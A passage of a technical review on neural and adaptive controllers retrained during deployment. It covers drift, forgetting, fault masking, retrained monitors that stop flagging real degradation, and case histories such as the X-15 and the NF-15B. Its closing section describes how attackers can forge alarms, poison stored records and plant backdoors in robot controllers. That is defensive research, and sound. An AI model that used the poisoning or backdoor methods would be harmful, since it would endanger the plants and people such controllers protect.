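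Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, linked bursting to a lack of excitation. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, constructed a bursting scenario that applies to a wide class of estimation methods and derived a limit on their worst-case performance. Switching to another method in that class therefore does not remove the problem.

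A proof that the controller tracks its target well does not rule out drift either. In *Implementation and Evaluation of Multiple Adaptive Control Technologies*, Campbell, Kaneshige and colleagues compared seven adaptive methods on a simulated transport aircraft. They note that the standard proof shows the tracking error stays within a limit but gives no information about the adaptive parameters, so designers must limit those separately.

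### The classical remedies and their costs

A dead zone stops updates while the residual is small. With a limit of 0.012, the valve estimate would never start to drift, because the meter's offset produces a residual of only 0.01. But the designer has to know the size of the disturbance, because with a limit of 0.005 the estimate would still drift halfway, to an error of 0.5. A dead zone also blocks useful corrections. If the valve lost a fifth of its strength at φ = 0.1, the residual would be only −0.01, and with the 0.012 limit the estimate would not change. Lippi compares such thresholds to those of human balance, in which the senses do not register very small movements.

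Leakage pulls each parameter back toward a chosen starting value θ₀. The update becomes

change in θ̂ = γ·[φ·e − σ·(θ̂ − θ₀)]

where σ sets the strength of the pull. With θ₀ = 1, σ = 0.001 and φ = 0.01, the final error falls from 1 to 0.09. But leakage cannot tell drift from a real change that the network has learned. Suppose scale halves the valve's strength, and the network learns the new value of 0.5 while the valve is moving a lot. Once the valve is almost still again, the estimate creeps back to 1.05, covering half the distance in about 1,260 updates. The network has then forgotten the scale and will be wrong at the next large movement.

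Projection keeps each parameter within fixed limits, and Campbell and colleagues describe it as the usual way to prevent drift and bursting. If the valve estimate must stay between 0.5 and 1.5, its error can reach only 0.5, which halves the burst but doesn't prevent it. The limits must also be wide enough for every change the network might need to learn. A valve that has lost 60 per cent of its strength needs an estimate of 0.4, which is outside this range, so the network could never represent it correctly.

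Added excitation deals with the cause by keeping the plant moving. If the controller alternately adds 0.1 to the valve's position and subtracts 0.1 from it, the offset pushes the estimate up on one movement and down on the next. The average error falls from 1 to about 0.01, but the flow swings by ten times the offset. Such swings may be unacceptable in a plant already close to a safety limit. A history stack of informative records can replace some of this movement, provided the plant has not changed since engineers collected them.

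*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) treats bursting as one of several failures that engineers have to understand before they can trust adaptive control. Engineers often combine remedies. NASA's F-15, for example, used dead zones, leakage and limits on the weights together.

### Three errors in a simulated joint

Lippi's theory distinguishes three errors that arise as a network moves from training to deployment. The Closed-Loop Identification Error is the bias the network learns from data recorded under feedback. The Action Error appears when engineers deploy the network with frozen weights and its actions move the plant away from the states in the training data. The Tracking Error arises when the network keeps learning. As its weights change, the plant visits different states, so the best weights keep changing too.

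The Action Error can be larger than the mistake that causes it. If an existing controller keeps the plant stable, then for small, steady errors

shift in the plant's state ≈ push from the faulty weights / (1 − m)

where m is the factor by which the closed loop multiplies a deviation at each step. A push of 0.01 shifts the plant by 0.02 if m is 0.5 and by 0.1 if m is 0.9. Near the best operating point the resulting loss grows with the square of the shift, so a shift five times as large costs 25 times as much. The formula is valid only close to that point, and it predicts a limited shift, not a runaway.

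For a network that continues to learn, Lippi recommends making the learning slow relative to the plant's response. Suppose a joint takes 20 steps to settle after its controller changes. If the weights change a lot at every step, the joint's current error depends on the weights from all of the last 20 steps, but the gradient is computed as if only the latest weights caused it. If the weights change slowly enough, the joint has nearly settled for the current weights, and the gradient is a fair guide to improving them. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) had already proved a stability criterion for slow adaptation and noted that small lags in the plant could make a condition in earlier theory fail.

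To test the theory, Lippi simulated an exoskeleton joint that becomes stiffer as it bends. Its angle x, in radians, follows

x(t+1) = 1.05·x(t) + 0.15·x(t)³ + u(t) + noise

and cannot go beyond 5 radians in either direction. A conventional controller was active throughout. The network, which had eight hidden neurons, supplied a correction to that controller's output.

The training data came from 150 steps in which the joint followed a smooth wave of 0.3 radians. At that angle the cubic term is only 0.004, about a sixth of the noise's standard deviation, so the stiffness was barely detectable in the data. At 1 radian the term is 37 times as large. Lippi then commanded a much larger movement, first with the network frozen and then with its weights adapting at every step.

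The frozen network diverged in 64 of 100 runs. The table gives the average squared tracking error over the other 36.

| Controller | Squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.20 |
| With frozen network | 0.12 |
| With well-tuned adaptation | 0.0044 |
| With adaptation too slow | 0.71 |
| With adaptation too fast | 19.3 |

Leaving out the diverged runs makes the frozen network look better than it was. Its average is better than that of the conventional controller alone, although the network failed in nearly two-thirds of its runs. The averages also don't show how well adaptation would have done in the 64 runs that the table excludes.

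The average error of 0.71 for slow adaptation may mislead in the opposite direction. The variance across the 36 runs was 14, which is very large for that average. One failed run with an error of about 22 and 35 runs with errors of about 0.09 would produce the same average and variance. If so, slow adaptation usually did better than the conventional controller but occasionally failed badly.

With fast adaptation, the typical error was about 4.4 radians, close to the joint's limit of 5, so the controller had essentially lost control of the joint. This version used a step size of 0.50. Unlike the well-tuned version, it had no cap on the gradient, and this may have contributed to the failure.

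Two further tests help show where the improvement came from. In one, Lippi used a training method designed to remove the identification bias and then froze the network. The error was 0.21, about the same as with the conventional controller alone, and the size of the movement was off by 48 per cent, so removing the bias from the training data was not enough. In the other, a classical adaptive controller without a neural network had an error of 0.0062, only about 40 per cent above the neural result, so most of the benefit seems to come from adaptation itself.

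The experiment has one joint, one kind of nonlinearity and a repeating movement. Learning from one sample at a time suits this task because the network can forget what it learned in one part of the movement and learn it again on the next cycle. Lippi expects this way of learning to cause trouble in devices that switch abruptly between modes, where a replay buffer may be necessary. In a machine with several joints, each joint's movement also disturbs the others.

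### The X-15's adaptive gain

Flight tests showed something very like drift and bursting long before these simulations. The third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, made 65 flights from 1961 to 1967 with an adaptive control system. The system, which was not neural, adjusted each axis's gain, which determines how strongly the control surfaces respond to a difference between the commanded and measured rotation.

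NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a system that raised the gain until the control loop was on the verge of oscillating, then adjusted it to keep the small oscillation below a preset size. This worked as long as the oscillation reached the sensors. But the mechanical linkage had some slack, which absorbed the small motions when the aircraft was hardly moving. With no oscillation to limit it, the gain drifted above the stable value. Once a larger motion took up the slack, the aircraft shook briefly. Engineers largely cured the shaking by limiting the speed of the actuators that drove the controls and by making the gain fall faster once an oscillation began.

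Other signals also led the system to set the wrong gain. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, report that turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements often contained the frequency that the system monitored, so it lowered the gain unnecessarily. Very large, slow signals saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the gain rose too high. The gain was usually not at its ideal value, but pilots seldom noticed. They rated the system about the same as the fixed-gain controls of the other two X-15s in most phases of flight, and better where the air was thin.

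Both kinds of error occurred on 15 November 1967, in the flight that killed Major Michael Adams. According to Thompson and Welsh, electrical interference, probably from an experiment in a wing pod, began about a minute after launch and repeatedly drove the gains down. The aircraft's small steering rockets switched off automatically when the average gain fell below 60 per cent, so they were off for most of the flight above the atmosphere. Adams had no cockpit indication that they were off. He apparently misread a display and turned the aircraft sideways to its path. It entered a spin at about 240,000 feet.

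The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, but by then the gains had risen to their maximum. It began to pitch violently up and down, with the tail surfaces moving as fast as they could, and the system did not lower the pitch gain as the air grew denser. The same surfaces controlled roll, so Adams lost effective control of both axes, and the aircraft broke up at about 60,000 feet. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only fatal aerospace accident involving the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

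Investigators have disagreed about how much blame the adaptation deserves. Thompson and Welsh argue that it was not the sole cause, since faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final oscillation. But they still fault the adaptive system because it was supposed to work despite such limitations. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, put more weight on the untested experiment and on ground controllers who did not abort the flight after clear signs of malfunction. They list the design of the adaptive gain as a contributing factor, and conclude that the oscillation it induced destroyed the aircraft and that disengaging the system would probably have prevented the loss.

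Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, blame the controller more directly. They simulated the flight with a reconstruction of the original system and represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the control surface on one side. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spinning dive. A modern adaptive controller, designed with a stability proof, recovered from the same fault. But the simulated fault differs from the one Thompson and Welsh describe, in which the interference lowered the gains and disabled the steering rockets, and the simulation did not reproduce the recovery from the spin. It shows that the old controller could not cope with one severe fault, but not why the real aircraft crashed. A later version of the analysis, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is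 more cautious and describes how events "might have led" to the crash.

The brief shaking is consistent with drift from too little movement. The fatal oscillation had a different cause. The aircraft was moving violently, and the large signals masked the one that would have lowered the gain. Added excitation would have helped with the first problem but not the second.

### Neural adaptation on the F-15 and F-18

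NASA's modified F-15 provides the most direct flight evidence on neural adaptation. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a failure that engineers simulated by changing how the canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wings, responded to the angle of the airflow. This change made the aircraft progressively less stable in pitch.

The network multiplied each input by a weight and added the results, using seven weights for pitch. It adjusted the weights 80 times a second to reduce the difference between the aircraft's response and an ideal model's. The dead zones were 20 per cent wider than the errors seen in simulated flights without a failure. The leakage grew with the error, so the weights did not leak away while the aircraft was following the model perfectly.

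Two margins describe how close the aircraft was to instability. The gain margin, converted here into a percentage, is how much of the control loop's strength the aircraft could lose before becoming unstable. The phase margin is how much more lag it could tolerate, measured in degrees of a cycle.

| Canard setting | Gain margin, no adaptation | Gain margin, adaptation | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, adaptation |
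|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |

Adaptation made little difference in the mildest failure but restored most of the lost stability in the most severe one. The aircraft also followed the ideal model more closely, but a pilot could still have told the two apart. The pilots had not yet tried formation flying or tracking another aircraft with the failure active. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (2007) that the F-15's rolling oscillations had occurred with a different simulated failure, a fault in one of the tail surfaces.

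In the canard tests, the weights jumped when the failure began and, rather than settling, changed again whenever a manoeuvre produced errors outside the dead zones. The largest later change came from a frequency sweep, in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth faster and faster. At the highest frequencies no aircraft of this kind could have kept up with the command, but the network treated the lag as an error to correct. When the pilot repeated the sweep at the −1.50 setting, the weights kept changing and one of them reached its limit.

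After the second sweep, the aircraft matched the ideal model better than before. But the loop's strength had increased, which reduced the margin against oscillation at high frequencies, and a resonance was beginning to appear at about 15 radians per second. Bosworth warns that further adaptation could eventually have excited vibrations in the airframe. The network did not measure its stability margin, so it would have reacted only after an oscillation had started.

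More excitation would not have prevented this, because the pilot's sweep was already a strong excitation. The network was adjusting its weights to remove an error that no choice of weights could remove. According to Bosworth, a sharp evasive manoeuvre or a strong gust might have a similar effect, so the problem is not confined to test flights. Liu and colleagues' proposed novelty detector might have kept the sweep out of training, but it might also have kept out data from the failure. Bosworth suggests including the stability margin in the adaptation and letting the ideal model change when the aircraft cannot match it.

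The margins in the table are approximations. Standard stability analysis assumes a controller that does not change, so Bosworth fixed the weights at their average values during the sweep. Calculations with the weights from different moments gave results on either side of the directly measured response, which supports the approximation for these flights. This agreement does not guarantee that the aircraft would have stayed stable as the weights continued to change.

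NASA later used an F/A-18 to test an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket. Like the X-15's system, it adjusts the gain of an existing controller and has no neural network. According to *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18*, the first design objective is to "do no harm", which means returning to the original controller's settings when adaptation is not needed. In flight, engineers deliberately amplified a vibration of the airframe until the control loop became unstable, and the adaptive system suppressed it. Returning to the original settings keeps the gain from ending a quiet period far from its starting point. As with leakage, the controller also loses what it has learned, so if a fault is still present when the next demanding manoeuvre begins, the controller has to adapt again.

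## How a retrained controller can get worse without raising an alarm

Parameter drift stays hidden because a plant held steady never exposes the bad weights. Retraining can also do damage that the usual indicators miss, because some measure only the plant's current conditions and others change along with the controller.

### Forgetting conditions that have not occurred lately

Suppose storms send extra water into the tank for a few weeks each spring, and the network retrains on the last three months of records. By autumn those records contain no storms, so nothing in the training data keeps the weights suited to them. Each update may make the network less accurate in storms in exchange for a slightly better fit to dry weather. The residual stays small while the network only has to predict dry weather, and the error appears in the first storm of the following spring.

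*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in a simulated car park. A car learned four kinds of parking in turn (perpendicular, diagonal at 25 degrees, diagonal at 50 degrees and parallel), with 500,000 training steps on each. The researchers tested all four skills throughout, including those no longer in training.

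They compared three learning algorithms. PPO learns only from records the current version of the controller produced, then discards them. SAC learns from a replay buffer, which here held 1,000,000 records. Drama learns a model of the car's surroundings and trains a controller inside that model.

The PPO and Drama controllers became much worse at perpendicular parking as soon as training on diagonal parking began, while they improved at the new task. SAC kept the old skill until about step 1,250,000, probably because of the size of its buffer. The first 500,000 records came from perpendicular parking. They made up half of the buffer at step 1,000,000, a quarter at step 1,250,000 and none at step 1,500,000. An engineer who tested the SAC controller soon after the first change of task would have concluded that it did not forget.

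The networks were large enough for all four tasks, because all three algorithms did about as well when training switched among the tasks at random as they had on each task alone. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, helped PPO only a little. By the end of training, PPO's success on the earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points without the penalty and 76 with its best settings.

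A controller can also get worse when conditions return to normal. In experiments for the doctoral dissertation *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), systems that learned online got worse when a disturbance began and again when it ended, because by then they had adapted to it. The dissertation's remedy is to treat the restored conditions as a new disturbance and start the same recovery procedure. In the tank, a newly cleaned drain would need the same checks as a blocked one.

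Engineers can check for forgetting by keeping a set of tests from earlier conditions. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) included such a set in a framework for the US Navy, described in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*. They tried the framework on images of rotated digits, not on a controller. Because live images arrive without labels, their monitor cannot measure accuracy on them directly. It relies instead on indirect signs of confidence, and uses the stored tests to check for forgetting. These tests can reveal forgetting only in the conditions they cover.

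*Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, which accepts an update only if the new controller exactly reproduces a protected set of earlier successful runs. Over two updates, one controller went from handling 14 of 27 test conditions to 21 and then 23, without losing any it had already handled. On another controller, the procedure stopped after one update in both repetitions. It could target only conditions that the original controller had also failed, so it could not repair a failure that an update had introduced.

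### Forgetting a safety limit

A retrained controller may still be able to perform its task but no longer do so safely. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, April 2026) compared eight learning methods on simulated robots, with five runs per method.

Two of the robots had to run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. Every million steps, these robots lost some of their legs or got them back. The third robot was an arm that turned off a tap, pushed a button and closed a drawer, then did all three again, with a coffee mug standing in the way. The speed limits and the rule against tipping the mug never changed. Each step above the speed limit added to a robot's cost, and so did tilting the mug.

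The researchers measured retention each time a robot returned to an earlier task:

forgetting = (score at the end of the last visit − score on return) / (final score − initial score)

The table gives average results for the two-legged runner. CPO restricts each update so that the expected cost stays within a limit. Safe EWC, one of the researchers' own methods, uses elastic weight consolidation and subtracts five times the cost from the reward.

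| Method | Reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| PPO with elastic weight consolidation | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| PPO with replayed records | 505 | 0.17 | 667 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

CPO kept to the speed limit far better than PPO but forgot more than twice as much. Replaying old records led to the least forgetting and little speeding, mainly because the robot never learned to run fast. Safe EWC had the best balance on this robot, though the amount of speeding varied widely between runs and tasks. With the arm, Safe EWC completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, compared with 85 per cent for CPO and 89 per cent for PPO. Its forgetting score there was low, at 0.07, but it had learned little that it could forget.

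With CPO, the arm's safety violations jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button. They jumped again when the arm returned to the button, even though it had already practised that task and the rule about the mug had not changed. Few violations on one task were therefore no evidence that the arm would stay safe on the next. All these methods also treat safety as an average, so a long quiet period can hide a short burst of violations. The learners were told about every task change, but a real controller would depend on a monitor to detect it, which could make the burst longer.

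In a side experiment, Coursey and colleagues added the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results matched those of the version with no safety term to every reported digit. The researchers suggest that the term was too weak compared with the others, but more likely the measured cost is a fixed number by the time training uses it. Its gradient with respect to the weights is then zero, so the term has no effect on training at any strength. Engineers who saw a safety term in the loss could easily assume that it was protecting the plant.

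### Losing the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data after long training. A controller with this problem may still perform its current task and all its earlier ones perfectly. The damage appears only when the plant changes and retraining corrects less of the error than it once would have.

One suspected cause is neurons that stop responding. Suppose a neuron in the tank's network outputs

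max(0, h − b)

where h is the level and b is an adjustable weight. If an update pushes b up to 3 m and the tank never rises above 2.5 m, the neuron outputs zero for every record. Its gradient is then also zero, so further training on these records cannot bring b back down. As long as other neurons make up for the loss, the residual doesn't change, but the network has less capacity for its next task. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, list other suspected causes, including weights that have grown too large and training algorithms whose running averages still reflect earlier tasks.

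Researchers have no direct test for loss of plasticity because they have not agreed on its cause. *AltNet* (2025) follows earlier work in judging plasticity by performance. In a deployed controller, this evidence appears only after the plant has changed. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* points out a further difficulty in reinforcement learning, where the learner's actions determine its data. If learning slows, the network may have lost plasticity, or its actions may be producing uninformative data.

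In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Robot Locomotion* (2024), loss of plasticity was one reason a method for four-legged robots had trouble learning any task after the first, and the remedy was to reset the weights that earlier tasks did not need. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bordne and Biedenkapp added noise to the measurements and actions in three simulated control tasks. The noise could speed up plasticity loss in harder tasks but help preserve plasticity in easier ones. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable estimates of future reward did more damage than gradual loss of plasticity. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues found that the amount of random variation in a PPO controller's actions also significantly affects plasticity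 loss.

Liu and Mou argue that the usual experiments exaggerate the loss of plasticity because they change tasks abruptly, for example by giving every image a new random label. When they blended each task into the next, networks kept their plasticity for much longer. They reason that gradual change moves the best weights a little at a time, so gradient descent can follow them, whereas a sudden change can leave the network's weights stuck in a poor solution.

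The tests used images and text. If the result also holds for control, a gradual change, such as scale building up in a drain, should do less harm than an abrupt one, such as a new pump. Engineers could soften an abrupt change by gradually raising the share of new records in the training data, but the controller would meanwhile keep using a model they know is wrong.

A practical check for lost plasticity is to train a fresh network on the records used for an update and compare it with the updated network. The comparison needs many records, because with only a few the fresh network will usually do worse even if the updated one has lost some plasticity.

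### Fault masking

Fault masking occurs when retraining fits the model to a faulty sensor's readings, so the fault no longer shows up as an anomaly. This happened with Hammond and colleagues' drifting flow sensor. When the network also controls the plant, it drives the plant to the wrong operating point.

Suppose the tank's target level is 2 m and its level sensor starts to read 5 per cent low. The model predicts the settled level from the valve opening.

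| Stage | True level (m) | Reading (m) | Prediction (m) | Residual (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |
| Fault begins | 2.000 | 1.900 | 2.000 | −0.100 |
| Controller restores the reading | 2.105 | 2.000 | 2.105 | −0.105 |
| After retraining | 2.105 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |

The controller receives a low reading and opens the valve by another 2.6 per cent, which raises the true level to 2 / 0.95 = 2.105 m. Before retraining, the model is accurate and the residual correctly indicates the fault. Retraining then raises the model's drainage constant k by 2.6 per cent, as if the drain had widened. The residual returns to zero and the reading is exactly on target, but the water stays 5.3 per cent too high.

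The plant's ordinary alarms may not help if they use the same sensor. If the high-level alarm is set at 2.2 m, it will now sound at a true level of 2.32 m. In a tank with walls 2.3 m high, the water will overflow before the alarm sounds.

Moving the tank to another level exposes a slipped sensor, but a proportional error is harder to find. At every valve opening, the settled reading is

0.95·(c·u/k)²

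which is exactly what a healthy sensor would show in a tank with the larger drainage constant. The speed of change does differ. With the valve shut, the retrained model predicts that the reading will fall about 5 per cent faster than it does. But if retraining can also adjust the tank's floor area, it can settle on an area 5.3 per cent too large and match the speed as well. No further record from that sensor, at any level, would then expose the fault.

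Detecting the problem requires information from another source, such as a second sensor or a measuring rod. The tank's drawings would also reveal it, since the floor of a steel tank doesn't expand by 5 per cent.

A slow fault may never trigger an alarm. Suppose the sensor's reading falls by 0.1 per cent a week and engineers retrain the model every weekend. The residual grows to only 2 mm before each update removes it, well below the sensor noise of 1 cm. After a year the sensor reads 5 per cent low. With a fixed model, the average residual would have passed a CUSUM allowance of 0.5 cm in the third week. For this reason, engineers who retrain on a schedule can keep the original model running alongside the new one and record how far the learned constants have moved.

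### When the monitor learns too

Monitors also go out of date, and one that raises too many false alarms may itself need retraining. In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella developed a framework for retraining monitors and tested it in a driving simulator with three tracks.

A network called DAVE-2 steered the car from camera images. The monitor was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It was trained on one sunny lap of each track, so it rebuilt familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. It raised an alarm when the rebuilding error exceeded a fixed limit, set to flag about 5 per cent of normal images.

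The framework checks each alarm against how well the car is driving. One version treats the alarm as false and stores the image for retraining if the car is less than 1.5 m from the centre of the road (0.5 m on one of the tracks). Another version runs the steering network 128 times with different neurons switched off each time, and treats the alarm as false if the outputs are close to each other. Retraining then gives the most weight to the images that the monitor rebuilt worst.

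Retraining the largest monitor, which was trained with a loss that keeps similar images close together in compressed form, cut the average number of false alarms in a sunny test drive from 149 to 3 with the distance check and to 11 with the agreement check. In rain heavy enough to make the car crash or leave the track, the share of failures it predicted three seconds ahead rose from 73 per cent to 91 per cent with either check.

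These tests kept DAVE-2's weights fixed, so they don't show what happens when the monitor and the controller are both retrained. Suppose an update to the steering network makes the car take a bend 1.2 m from the centre instead of 0.3 m. The camera now views the road from an unfamiliar position, and the monitor correctly raises an alarm. But 1.2 m is below the 1.5 m limit, so the framework stores the images as false alarms and trains the monitor to accept them. The alarms stop, although the car has lost three-quarters of its margin before the limit.

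The distance check would at least detect a car that went past 1.5 m. The agreement check might miss it, because the steering network can produce the same wrong output every time, as the five copies of TaxiNet sometimes did.

Resetting the alarm limit can hide a decline even if the monitor's weights stay the same. Suppose the errors on normal images average 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the limit is their 95th percentile, 133. A bad update to the controller raises the average to 140, and the monitor flags 64 per cent of images. If engineers then recompute the 95th percentile from the new images, the limit rises to 173 and the monitor again flags only 5 per cent, because a limit set this way flags 5 per cent of the images used to set it, however badly the car is driving.

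Stocco and Tonella's framework includes a new alarm threshold after retraining, but they kept the old one in their tests, which makes the fall in false alarms more convincing. They warn that the monitor may become less sensitive if the car drives acceptably through conditions that should count as abnormal, although they did not see this happen. They recommend keeping some older images for later retraining. This would help the monitor keep recognizing the original conditions, but it would not restore alarms for bad driving that the monitor already treats as normal. A frozen copy of the first monitor would still respond to that driving.

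### A moving baseline

A test that compares each version only with the one before can miss behaviour drift. Suppose engineers update a controller every week and accept any version that performs at most 1 per cent worse than the last. After a year, performance could be down to

0.99⁵² = 0.593

of its original value, a loss of about 41 per cent, even though every update passed. If the engineers had compared each version with the first, the total loss could not have exceeded 1 per cent.

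The 41 per cent is a worst case. If some updates help and others do harm, their effects will partly cancel. A steady decline requires updates that consistently make the controller worse, and these can look like reasonable trade-offs.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) simulated such trade-offs in diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. They judged each version by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. To pass, an update had to improve one of these and lose no more than 5 percentage points on the other. They call the resulting decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug in a series can be slightly worse than the last.

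Each simulated update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Every pair of updates therefore lowered each measure by 1.25 points, and 20 accepted updates would lower each by 12.5. Both measures consistently declined when the test compared each proposal with the last approved version. Comparing each proposal with all the approved versions limited the decline.

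Comparing proposals only with the first version can also let a controller get worse. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between 10 rounds of decline and 10 of improvement. A test against the first version approved almost every proposal, because even the declining versions were still better than the original, and much of the earlier improvement was lost. Testing against the last approved version gave the best average performance in this simulation, although it had failed in the first one.

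Feng and colleagues assumed that the patients stayed similar over time and that the software's predictions did not affect their outcomes. But a controller's plant changes over time, partly because of the controller's own actions. Last year's score may be due to a cleaner drain or a stronger valve, so engineers have to run the old and new versions under the same conditions to tell which is better.

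### The Amazon drone crashes

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg account carried by Claims Journal, reports that the first drone was 217 feet up when it cut power to its six propellers. The second did the same four minutes later at 183 feet. False readings from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, had led the software to act as if the drones had landed.

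RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of a US National Transportation Safety Board record, gives the probable cause of one crash as an incorrect altitude indication from a recent software update. The record lists no injuries.

The accounts differ on the weather. According to Claims Journal, the update had made rain more likely to confuse the sensors. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The cause of the false readings is therefore uncertain, though both accounts connect the crashes with the update.

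Amazon was testing a software upgrade, so the change came from engineers, not automatic retraining. The crashes are evidence of how much harm a bad update can do, but not of how often retraining produces one. The X-15's self-adjusting gain is closer to automatic retraining, though it didn't use a neural network.

Claims Journal reports that the MK30 drones also lacked a backup sensor that the previous model had carried. Like the tank with a single level sensor, they had one fewer independent measurement to check the false reading against.

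## How an attacker can exploit retraining

The false readings described so far came from faults, but an attacker can also produce them deliberately. Retraining makes their effect last, because the changed weights stay in place after the false readings stop. An attacker could forge the alarms that start retraining, put misleading records in the store, or shift the measurements so slowly that a retrained monitor treats them as normal. Researchers have studied these attacks with proofs, simulations, recorded data and laboratory robots.

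### Forged alarms

To forge an alarm, an attacker has to change the monitor's input signal, which usually means controlling a sensor or its connection. If someone made all the tank's level readings 1 cm too high, the CUSUM monitor would raise the same alarm as if scale had narrowed the drain. The false-alarm guarantees of event-triggered learning don't protect against this, because they cover only chance errors.

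Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe two ways a forged change does harm. When the data is otherwise stable, it makes the system adapt to false data. During a real change, it misdirects the learning and can slow or cancel the adaptation. Where retraining needs special trial runs, as in the gas-separation plant, a forged alarm would also lead to days of lost production.

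Korycki and Krawczyk tested both forged and real changes on 12 streams of data, six artificial and six from fields such as physics and network security. A classifier learned from each stream, and a drift detector signalled when it should adapt. In one test, the researchers gave between 5 and 25 per cent of the records wrong labels. In another, they inserted between 10 and 100 blocks of 250 artificial records, each imitating a coherent change. As the number of blocks grew, classifiers that relied on any of five standard detectors eventually did worse than random guessing. An attacker would need to be able to insert records into the stream and, for the coherent blocks, to know the genuine data well.

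The defence they tested was a detector that learns to reproduce normal records, tracks the trend in its errors and gives less weight to records that look corrupted. It had the best robustness score on all 12 streams in both tests. The ranking is more reliable than the scores, because the formula measures lost accuracy while the results treat higher values as better. None of the streams came from a plant under the classifier's control. In a controller, this defence could slow the response to a sudden fault, because the first genuine records of the fault may also look corrupted.

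### Poisoned records

An attacker can sabotage a retrained controller by altering stored records before training, without touching the running plant. *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021), which describes itself as the first analysis of this problem, found that very small changes to the data could make the resulting controller much worse. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) proved in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* that, for linear plants, altered records can cause any standard linear controller designed from them to destabilise the real plant, even if the attacker has no model of the plant.

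Work on robots has concentrated on backdoors. A controller with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its inputs, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), attackers who cannot reach the training code rely on poisoning the data. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrated a backdoor on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The paper notes that most earlier experiments used video games or simplified tasks in which the attacker controlled everything the learner observed.

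Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) proved in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* that no test of the stored data alone is guaranteed to find poisoned records. Suppose the water tank has a strain gauge on its wall, and the gauge's stored readings are the only information about the wall. A reading of 30 units at a level of 2 m could be an accurate record of a thick wall. It could also come from a thinner wall that strained by 40 units, if an attacker cut every reading by a quarter. The stored files would be identical in both cases, so no detector could tell them apart.

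The proof covers the worst case, in which the attacker knows everything about the plant. A clumsy forgery might still be easy to spot. But the result means that records that can be altered cannot guarantee that the wall's strain will stay within a limit. Shinohara and colleagues therefore recommend protected storage for every measurement that has a safety limit.

Their defence starts by controlling the plant with the protected records alone, while adding small random movements to the inputs. Once the live data vary enough, it learns how the unprotected measurements depend on the inputs and the protected measurements. It then recalculates the unprotected records, identifies the altered ones and returns to full control. The live data are sufficient after at most

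2 · (number of inputs + 1) · (steps of history used) − 1

steps. For a tank with one valve and ten steps of history, this is 39 steps, or 39 minutes at one reading a minute. Until then, the controller doesn't enforce any limit on the strain. The formula applies to a linear plant without noise, and a real plant would probably need longer. The method also assumes that the live measurements are honest. Shinohara and colleagues tested it on a simulated inverted pendulum.

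### When clean data strengthen the poison

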